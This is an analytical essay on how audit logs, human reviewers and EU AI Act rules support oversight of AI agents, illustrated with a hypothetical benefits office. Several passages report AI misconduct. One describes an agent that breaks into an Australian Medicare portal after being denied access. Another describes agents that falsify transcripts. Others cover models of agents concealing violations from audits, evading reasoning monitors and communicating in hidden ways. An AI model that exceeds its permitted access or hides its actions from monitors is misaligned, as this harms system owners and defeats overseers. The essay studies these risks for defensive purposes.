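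*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people, who could see its prediction. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing beyond that division of work. For the benefits office, this supports focusing reviewers on uncertain cases. But a model can confidently mistake gross pay for net, and if confident cases were automated, no reviewer would check that error.

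What an AI system is called may also affect how carefully people review its work. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports on an experiment by Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group. Of the 1,261 managers they surveyed, 23% worked in organisations that had put AI agents on the organisational chart. The researchers gave managers identical documents to review, and those who thought of the AI as a coworker checked its work less carefully.

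A good system also makes errors rare. When 99.5% of decisions are right, a reviewer who reads 100 a month will see a wrong one every two months on average. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent when errors are rare. The office could test its reviewers by planting known errors among the real cases. If they found 10 of 20, the best estimate would be that they catch 50% of errors, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 27% to 73%.

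### Authority to stop or reverse

The reader of a log may recognise an error but be unable to act on it. At the benefits office, an internal reviewer might have permission to read cases but not to reopen them. A caseworker might have the formal right to refuse a payment but also a target of 40 cases a day that makes it hard for her to do so. The log would record her approval the same way whether or not she felt free to withhold it.

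Authority to intervene is also less useful once an action has taken effect. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may fail when agents act very quickly or take irreversible steps. Such steps are becoming more common. Tech Policy Press reports that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for acting directly, such as those that edit files, run code or make financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. In the hardship grant run, the payment instruction left the office one minute after the approval. In July, the harness sent the refusal letter one minute after the model proposed it, so nobody could have stopped it by reading the log.

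*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that call for some kind of human involvement. Some restrict decisions made without any person, some require that officials can override the algorithm, and others ask for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that research on how people work with algorithms suggests they can't reliably do what these policies expect. Green also argues that requiring a person anyway makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system, because the person seems to take care of the faults.

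Human review that does less than promised can still be worth having, unless it does harm. A caseworker who catches even 20% of errors is better than nobody. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This is some evidence for keeping people involved, but not for assuming that they will correct the machine. Green's second objection is stronger because it concerns what the office would have done without human review. Without a caseworker's approval to reassure it, the office might have tested the search for earlier grants before letting the agent pay anyone.

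He proposes moving the burden of proof to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The benefits office could produce that evidence by planting errors, for example. The public could then review the agency's case. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand, override and stop them.

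### A consequence

Suppose a reviewer finds that the model counted a sister's loan as income, and the office corrects that one refusal. The instructions are still wrong, and other households with loans are still without their grants. To correct the error fully, the office would also have to write a new instruction, search for similar past cases, and make someone responsible for doing both by a deadline. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, making the same point about outside evaluators of AI companies, who "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

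Consequences can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control over the system, and this protects the technology's reputation. One of the paper's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, not that the valve had closed, but much of the blame went to the operators.

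An audit log can create a crumple zone by recording some people's roles more clearly than others'. The 11:40 entry identifies caseworker 117 and shows how briefly she had the case open. No entry identifies the programmer who let the harness continue after a failed search, or the manager who set the daily target. A disciplinary panel that starts from the log will consider the caseworker first. The office can correct this by also recording who approved the design and its limits.

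Punishment can also discourage reporting. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026), the business professor Timothy Laseter warns that companies may hide weaknesses if a report automatically brings a penalty or a shutdown. Caseworkers, who are often the first to notice that something is wrong, could do the same.

### The Post Office and Horizon

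From 1999, the British Post Office ran its branches on Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon kept extensive logs, though it did not use AI. Most branches belonged to subpostmasters, self-employed people whom the Post Office held liable for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, about 700 of them in prosecutions the Post Office brought itself.

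Fujitsu kept Horizon's branch transactions in an audit store, and its support staff kept a separate log of known errors. Subpostmasters could open neither. They could see the totals on their own terminals, but those were the figures in dispute. The Post Office could request data from the audit store, but the Court of Appeal found in 2021 that in many cases it had prosecuted without obtaining it. Notes of a 2010 meeting between Fujitsu and Post Office staff described a bug that affected about 60 branches and its possible effect on court cases about Horizon's reliability, but the prosecutions continued.

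The law made access to the records especially important. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer's records had to show that it had been working properly. After Parliament repealed that rule, courts presumed that a computer worked unless someone produced evidence that it didn't. A subpostmaster could look for such evidence only in records that Fujitsu and the Post Office held.

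She also faced records that other people could change. In December 2019, after a group of subpostmasters sued, High Court judge Peter Fraser found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

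Each party lacked something that oversight requires. The Post Office had the authority to stop the prosecutions but often didn't read the audit data. Fujitsu's support staff had the competence to recognise bugs but didn't decide whom to prosecute. The people who had reason to read the records closely had no access to them, and they bore the consequences for nearly twenty years.

### The Medicare portal

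In June 2026, OpenAI gave one of its agents a research task about medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. When the portal denied it access to certain information, the agent made the server carry out instructions it sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

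Most of the timeline comes from documents that a minister released to parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out. The table uses eastern Australian dates. The access took place early on 19 June there, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the date as 18 June.

| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
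| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the access by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's security team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness in the server | 88 |
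| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI's records must have contained enough to identify the access, because its staff later found it there, but nobody looked for weeks. The review that found it covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and began only after the Hugging Face attack in July. Without that attack, the entries might have stayed unread for much longer.

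It is less clear what the portal's server recorded. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said the government's systems had failed to detect the breach and that an investigation would examine why. The server had refused some of the agent's requests, but public websites routinely refuse requests, so a log of these refusals wouldn't necessarily have stood out.

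After finding the access, OpenAI waited another 29 days to tell Services Australia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company says it wanted to finish its investigation and then give a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared early findings sooner. During those weeks, OpenAI knew about the weakness, but Services Australia, which had the authority to close it, did not. OpenAI's email then sat for about 35 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, adds that Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

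Better logs at OpenAI would have done little to shorten any of these delays. Automatically searching new runs for signs of intrusion could have shortened the first 54 days, and an agreed deadline and a staffed emergency contact could have removed most of the remaining delay.

### Records made for review

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) reply constructively to critics of transparency by borrowing from administrative law, in which a court reviews how an authority reached a decision as well as the outcome. Their framework follows an automated decision from commissioning the system, through building the model and using it to make decisions, to later investigation. At each stage, the organisation should keep the technical and organisational records that a particular reviewer would need, but it doesn't have to disclose everything.

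At the benefits office, the commissioning records would show who decided that the agent could pay without a caseworker. The building and testing records would show whether anyone had tested the agent with a failed archive search. The run's log would contain the search, and the investigation records would show which complaints had led to changes. With all these records, the audit office could trace the wrong payment beyond caseworker 117 to the design that made it likely, which would reduce the danger Elish describes.

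This addresses Ananny and Crawford's complaint that disclosure can overwhelm a reader with information, but it doesn't ensure that anyone reads the log. Judicial review usually starts with a complaint, and a household that believes it was correctly refused won't complain. The office would still need to sample decisions itself to find those cases.

When someone does complain, a record can be decisive. In 2025, two staff members of the US government's efficiency department, DOGE, gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how DOGE adopted the answers wholesale to end more than 1,400 grants. No one overseeing the process stopped it. But the exchange survived, and in May 2026 a federal court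 used it as evidence that the government had discriminated unlawfully. The court rejected the government's argument that the answers had merely provided context, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion.

The recorded prompts didn't protect anyone's grant in 2025, but they made redress possible later because grant recipients sued and a court had the power to act. Without that record, the plaintiffs would have had to infer the motive from a list of cancelled grants.

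### Deterrence and concealment

Logs can also prevent violations if people expect someone to read them. *Audit Games* (2013) applies the economist Gary Becker's theory of crime to a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without a reason. An employee weighs the gain from snooping against the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. The hospital weighs the harm of violations against the cost of audits. It can deter most snooping without reading every entry, as long as the expected penalty is large enough.

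The deterrent wears off if the audits stop. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), also a theoretical paper, models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector has the capacity to audit often. Each missed audit makes the firm think it more likely that the inspector lacks that capacity. After enough missed audits, every firm that weighs its chances breaks the rules, even if the inspector is trying as hard as possible. At the benefits office, staff who never hear of a log review may also conclude that their auditors lack the capacity to audit often.

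Joshua Gans and Richard Holden extended this reasoning to AI agents in an October 2026 working paper. Their model is purely theoretical. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* outlines the model, in which a provider sets an agent's objective and decides when to inspect its actions. The agent can stay within its permission or take an unauthorised action, and it can spend effort on hiding what it did. More inspection deters some violations but gives agents more reason to hide the ones they still commit.

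A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. The penalty for a discovered violation is 100 points. An audit always discovers an open violation, but with 2 points of effort the agent can halve the chance of discovery. One kind of agent gains 5 points from a violation, and another gains 10.

| | Provider audits 3% of actions | Provider audits 8% of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an open violation | 3 points | 8 points |
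| Expected cost of a concealed violation | 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 points | 4 + 2 = 6 points |
| Agent that gains 5 points | Violates openly | Complies |
| Agent that gains 10 points | Violates openly | Violates and conceals it |

With equal numbers of both kinds, every audit in the first column finds a violation, but only one in four does in the second. Findings per audit have fallen by 75%, while violations have fallen by only 50%, so a provider that judged its progress by the findings would overestimate it.

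Gans and Holden also show that rare random audits can deter every kind of agent in their model under three conditions. Some evidence must survive concealment, the agent must not learn before it acts which actions the provider will audit, and the provider must be able to set a high enough penalty. In the simplified version, auditing 1% of actions with a penalty of 2,000 points is enough, because the agent then loses 12 points on average even if it conceals a violation. But if it could destroy all the evidence by giving up 2 points, it would lose only those 2 points, whatever the penalty. The benefits office therefore has another reason to keep the model away from the log store and to use the bank's records.

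The model may not describe real agents well, because it makes the penalty part of the agent's objective, and a provider can't be sure that training has given an agent the intended objective. The agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified transcripts because they expected a program to read them. This fits the prediction, but one incident can't test the model. Gans and Holden also consider a task that nobody can complete within the rules. If the agent gets credit only for completion, it loses little by trying something forbidden, so they suggest also giving credit for stopping and reporting the problem. The benefits office could do this by counting a referral to a caseworker as a success when the archive doesn't respond.

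### Live alerts and automated readers

A log can support oversight during a run if a program watches it and alerts someone. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion with AI-assisted defences, according to Buie-Moltz, while the Medicare access went unnoticed for weeks. In the hardship grant run, the archive search failed at 09:03 and the caseworker approved the payment at 11:40. An alert when the search failed would have left more than two and a half hours to warn her. The office could also have blocked payment until someone repeated the search.

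Programs can also read every finished case, which people can't. Suppose a program flags 80% of the office's wrong decisions and 5% of its correct ones. Each month it would flag 40 wrong decisions and about 498 correct ones. Reviewers would read about 540 cases, slightly more than in the 5% random sample, but 40 of them would be errors instead of two or three. If the reviewers recognised half of those errors, 20 households would get a correction.

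Because people have to check what the program flags, the gain depends as much on its false-positive rate as on how many errors it detects. If it flagged 15% of correct decisions, the total number of flagged cases would rise to about 1,530, and reviewers with time for 500 would reach only about 13 of the 40 errors. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) finds a similar effect in a theoretical model of a regulator, where partial investment in AI monitoring can cause congestion instead of deterrence.

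Automated readers also have blind spots. If the office uses the same model to make decisions and to review them, the reviewer may mistake gross pay for net in the same cases. A program that reads an agent's written reasoning can miss a violation that the reasoning doesn't mention. Science News' *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* reports that such monitoring can falter when the reasoning is the main clue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that monitoring may pressure agents to communicate in hidden ways, which would make the record less useful.

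*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) measured how often agents break a rule without mentioning it in their reasoning. Agents had to recommend a supplier under a regulation that required a certified one. In 96% of 6,743 violations, the agent mentioned the regulation in its reasoning, so a program that read the reasoning would have had evidence to find. In the other 4%, about 270 cases, the agent recommended an uncertified supplier purely on grounds such as cost or quality. The share of violations with no mention of the regulation ranged from 1.6% for Llama 4 to 7.4% for Mistral Small, although Mistral Small ranked second for obeying the rule overall. An office that picks the most obedient model may therefore get one whose remaining violations are harder to find in its reasoning.

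Looking up each recommended supplier in the list of certified ones would easily have caught all 270 silent violations. The benefits office can do the same for the twelve-month rule by comparing every payment with the bank's records of earlier grants. That comparison requires no account of the model's reasoning, and it would have found the spring payment on the day the second payment was made. Someone would still have had to receive the result and be able to act on it.

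## The European Union's logging rules and draft standards

No law yet requires the benefits office to sample its refusals or let a caseworker stop its agent. The EU's AI Act will make some of this compulsory for systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex I of the Act covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and Annex III lists other high-risk uses. These include systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. An agent that pays and refuses hardship grants almost certainly falls under Annex III. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but the office's agent makes decisions.

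If the office bought a finished system, it is only a deployer. Under the Act, however, a public authority is also a provider if it commissions a system and puts it into service under its own name. An office that bought a model, a harness and a payment service from three companies and had them combined could therefore have the duties of both a provider and a deployer.

### Dates after the 2026 amendment

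The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment postponed them six days before that date, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in writing standards and setting up national authorities.

| Date | What applies |
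|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including Articles 72, 73 and 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 for Annex III systems, such as the office's |
| 2 August 2028 | The same four articles for Annex I systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

The last date matters most to the benefits office. A system in service before the high-risk rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if its design hasn't changed. The office's agent was already paying grants in June 2026. If its design stays the same, the office may have no logging duties under the Act until four years after the wrong payment. It's unclear whether a new model from the same supplier would count as a significant change and end the exemption early.

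The first row also needs a qualification. The amendment postponed only part of the Act, and Articles 72, 73 and 86 are outside that part. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, a page written before the amendment, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the right to an explanation. But all three articles concern high-risk systems, and the article that determines which systems are high-risk was postponed. Until that article applies, the other three probably have little practical effect, though this isn't stated in the amendment.

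### The ability to log

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. This is a design requirement, so it falls on the provider. A deployer that switched off logging in a compliant system would be answerable under a different article, which requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions.

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the log three purposes. It must record events that help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring after the sale, and support the deployer's monitoring during use. At the benefits office, a failed archive search could matter for the first purpose, and the share of the agent's proposals that caseworkers reject could matter for the other two.

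For such a system, Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" but doesn't list any fields to log. The provider decides whether to record the model version, the retrieved documents or the approver's name.

It is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The log of such a system must contain at least:

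- the start and end of each use
- the database against which the system checked its input
- the input that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance guide, wrongly presents this list as the minimum for every high-risk system. The error matters for the hardship grant, where the office's original log identified the approver only as "caseworker". The Act explicitly forbids that omission in a face recognition log but not in a benefits log.

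### Who keeps the logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs their systems generate "to the extent such logs are under their control". According to Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, they must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) gives deployers the same duty in nearly the same words.

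The audit office arrived three months after the payment, so a log kept for six months would still have existed. But the grant office's own rule covers the previous twelve months. If the grant office deletes the log of a spring decision in the autumn, it cannot show how it reached that decision when the household applies again in winter. Six months is a poor default for this grant, and an appropriate retention period is arguably at least a year.

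The words about control leave a gap if several companies run the system. Neither the harness company nor the office controls the model company's copy of the July refusal. The amended Article 25(4) partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amendment also makes breaches of this duty punishable by fines. A careful provider could use the agreement to make the model company store trace identifiers and keep its entries for more than 30 days. But the agreement has to cover only what the provider needs to comply, which may be less than an investigator needs.

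Article 21 lets a competent authority demand access to the logs that the provider controls. Under the amended Article 77, a body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, can request records through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The municipal audit office would probably have to rely on its powers under national law, which the amendment leaves intact. Neither article gives the household access to the log.

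### Oversight, monitoring and incident reports

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret, override or reverse its output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them.

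Time isn't on that list, so someone would have to argue that a target of 40 cases a day deprives a caseworker of the necessary support.

Neither article requires a person to approve each decision of a benefits system. The office's agent could send a refusal letter that nobody had reviewed and still comply with Article 14, if staff had effective means to oversee the system and reverse its decisions. For remote biometric identification, however, Article 14(5) generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, much as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended two keys for a sensitive action.

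Two articles on monitoring come closer to requiring that someone read the log. Article 26(5) requires the office to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the office has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a written plan. The Commission was originally going to impose a template for these plans, but under the amendment it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

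Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the regulator as soon as it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the AI system and the incident. The report is due at the latest 15 days after the provider or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A single mistaken payment of 400 euros is unlikely to qualify. If the agent refused people because of their ethnic origin, that probably would, since EU law forbids such discrimination in social protection.

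The 15 days run from the moment of awareness. An office that never looks for a pattern in its refusals will not become aware of one, so the deadline gives it no reason to look. Any pressure to look has to come from the monitoring duties, which don't specify how many cases anyone must read.

Article 73 also prohibits the provider from investigating by altering the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes, unless it has first informed the authorities. An investigator who re-runs the July refusal with different instructions should therefore use a separate copy of the system.

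Providers and deployers that neglect their main duties face fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. But each member state decides whether and how much its public authorities can be fined, so the benefits office may face no fine.

### Explaining a refusal

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer if they consider that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the deployer must have based it on the output of a high-risk system. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also applies to decisions that a person made with the system's help.

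The right under Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, and the GDPR already gives people information about decisions made solely by automated means. A commentary by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because of this overlap. The consumer organisation BEUC is more hopeful, and its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively.

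The EU Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment found her credit insufficient. She wanted to know how the credit agency had reached that result. The Court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

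The July refusal falls under this ruling because no caseworker saw it before the letter went out. The office could not simply send the household its log, because the Court found that kind of step-by-step description insufficient. If re-runs had shown that the sister's loan made the difference, the office also could not copy the model's recorded reasoning about gross pay. It could instead write, "Without the loan, the system would very probably have approved your application," which is close to what the Court had in mind.

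The office has to re-run the case on the same model version to write that sentence. However, no article of the AI Act discussed here requires the model company to keep an old version running so that a household can get an explanation.

Under the ruling, a company also can't refuse an explanation just by calling the information a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This helps less if the organisation that owes the explanation never had the information, as may be true of a benefits office that rents its model.

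It is less certain that the GDPR right covers the payment the caseworker approved at 11:40. The Court held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that an automated credit score can itself count as a decision if another company relies heavily on it. A household could argue that the caseworker, who approved the payment in 77 seconds, relied just as heavily on the agent's proposal.

### What a harmonised standard does in law

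Article 12 is too general for a programmer to work from, and harmonised technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request to support EU laws. For AI, the bodies are CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. Once they publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the standard provides a presumption of conformity after it is referenced in the EU's Official Journal.

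If a provider follows such a standard, its system is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it must demonstrate compliance without the presumption. The presumption concerns the system's design, so it doesn't establish that any particular log entry is true or that the benefits office monitors its agent.

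The standards are late, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) described an exceptional procedure for speeding them up. If a draft passes its public enquiry, the bodies skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. If the logging standard takes this route, its first published version could contain a weakness that someone pointed out during the enquiry and still carry the presumption of conformity.

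### The two drafts

ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard that describes how AI systems should log events. The European draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, refers to it and connects it with the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this as a deliberate division of labour, in which the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European draft maps it to the law.

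Neither prEN 18229-1 nor ISO/IEC 24970 appears to have become a European standard yet. CEN's listing for prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, shows that the draft went out for public enquiry on 28 May 2026 and is due for publication on 30 May 2027. That would leave about six months for the Commission's review and for providers to adapt before the December deadline. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026, according to Smith. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, still lists the European version as a final draft, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists the international version as one. The year 2026 in DIN's title doesn't confirm that the international version has been published.

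The public can read only the opening pages of each draft for free. The preview of prEN 18229-1 ends before the clauses on log protection and on which events to log. The preview of ISO/IEC 24970 comes from the November 2025 draft, which may differ from the final one, and ends before the clauses on triggers, required information and storage. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the full 56-page November draft from 105.20 euros. A household would have to spend more than a quarter of its grant to check whether the office's log meets the standard. In 2024, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about toy safety standards that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law, but these drafts are not yet harmonised standards.

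The most useful definition in the free pages of prEN 18229-1 describes an event as a change of state or circumstances. A note adds "an expected change of circumstances or of states which does not occur", so the archive's failure to answer at 09:03 is an event.

For Article 12, traceability means that someone can reconstruct enough from the logs for a competent authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The July refusal could pass this test even if the household was entitled to the grant, because the agent was the version the office had bought and was doing what the office had bought it for.

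Providers also have to set the level of traceability according to the harm that could occur. If the harm is irreversible, the draft requires them to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it to a cause, which could take much longer than six months. Harm includes economic interference with fundamental rights, even if the person affected doesn't know about it. A provider applying this definition would have to consider households that were wrongly refused, believed the decision was correct, and never complained.

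CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), which carries the preview of ISO/IEC 24970, sets broader requirements. Logging must let a reader trace connections between events, where this is feasible and necessary for managing risk. The technical documentation must justify the criteria for choosing which events to log and specify what the system does if the log store is full. According to the draft, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

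### The rules against the engineering

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Summaries often lose these distinctions. *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German electrical engineering association VDE, covers parts of the drafts that the previews leave out but sometimes presents the rules as stricter than they are.

| Does anything require... | AI Act | Free pages of the drafts | VDE's summary |
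|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper evidence? | Not explicitly | ISO/IEC 24970: identify integrity needs; tamper checks are one option | Secure storage and strict access controls |
| A writer independent of the harness? | No | ISO/IEC 24970: the logging component can be inside or outside the system | The Act requires "internal" logging |
| Records of retries? | Not explicitly | None; the relevant clause is in the paid part | Logs "must" include retry attempts |
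| That someone reads the log? | Monitoring, with no set amount of reading | ISO/IEC 24970: documentation recommends how often to monitor | Rules on who may have access |

A provider could meet the ISO draft's integrity clause by deciding that password protection is enough. The draft's free pages don't mention hash chains or an outside copy of the latest fingerprint. The draft defines auditability as the ability to collect and make available the evidence needed for an audit, without requiring that evidence to be trustworthy, as Nian and colleagues do. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist attacks by "unauthorised third parties", which could include someone who breaks in to change the log but does not include IT staff who have permission to edit it.

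Article 12 requires automatic recording but doesn't specify who must do it, so VDE's word "internal" is an inference. The ISO draft explicitly allows a logging component outside the system. The office could follow the draft with an independent recorder like the one Dai and colleagues built, but also with a harness like SWE-agent, which writes its own log and leaves out some tool calls.

VDE lists failed operations, retry attempts and fallbacks among the information that logs must capture under ISO/IEC 24970. The draft's table of contents divides the clause on this information into required and recommended items, but readers have to buy the draft to see which group includes retries. Under the European draft's definition, the bank's missing answer at 11:41 is an event, but the provider still has to judge whether it is relevant enough to log. If the client library hides retries from the harness,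 even a requirement to log them would have little effect unless the provider tested for hidden retries.

The ISO draft requires the provider to recommend in its documentation how often someone should monitor relevant events. This could matter more than anything else in the last row, because Article 26(5) requires the office to follow the provider's instructions on monitoring. If those instructions specify a review of 100 refusals a month, the office is legally required to do it once the article applies. If they recommend only "regular" monitoring, an office that opens the log twice a year can claim to have followed them.

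## Audit-trail rules in government, finance, medicine and vehicles

The free pages of Europe's draft standards don't specify how to protect a log or how often someone must open it. Regulators of stockbrokers and drug factories settled such matters long ago, and the UN's rules for self-driving cars now require a very small log. These rules differ in which events the record must cover, who writes it, what protects it, how long an organisation must keep it, and who must read it. Few of the rules below could bind a municipal benefits office in the EU, but it could borrow from all of them.

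### Records of changes in finance and medicine

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates how stockbrokers keep records of trades, accounts and business messages. Under its Rule 17a-4, a broker with electronic records can either store them in a form that nobody can overwrite or erase, known as "write once, read many" (WORM), or use a system that allows changes but keeps an audit trail of them (eCFR, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, July 2026 text). The trail must show every modification and deletion, when it was made and, where applicable, who made it, and it must let a reader re-create the original record.

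Broker-dealers once had to keep their electronic records in a write-once, read-many (WORM) format. SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) added an audit trail as an alternative, and brokers had to comply with the amended rule from May 2023. The change lets many brokers keep records in their ordinary business systems, according to the SEC staff guide *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023).

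Suppose caseworker 117 tried to change her number to 104 in a log that followed this rule. A WORM store would block the change. The other kind of system would allow it but keep the old number, the time of the change and the login used to make it. An auditor could find the original either way, but the second option depends more on the firm's own administrators, who may be able to switch the audit trail off. The rule also doesn't require anyone outside the firm to hold a fingerprint of the log.

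Rule 17a-4 has stricter requirements for records kept on other companies' computers. A broker that uses a cloud provider remains responsible for its records, and the provider must promise the SEC in writing that it won't impede an examination. If the broker needs the provider's help to access or decrypt the records, the provider must make a stricter promise to hand them over itself. The benefits office has no such promise from the model company.

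In medicine, the audit-trail clause is in Part 11 of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations, which dates from 1997 and covers electronic records that the FDA requires. The June 2026 text of eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that "independently record" when an operator creates, modifies or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record and let the FDA review and copy it.

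In both rules, "audit trail" means a history of changes to a record, while AI engineers usually use the term for a history of what a system did. An audit trail that met these rules would show whether anyone had edited the July refusal afterwards, but not what the model had read, unless another rule required that text to be kept as a record. Brokers and drug companies are subject to such rules, which list in detail the records they must keep. An office that copied only the audit-trail clause would still have to write its own list of required records.

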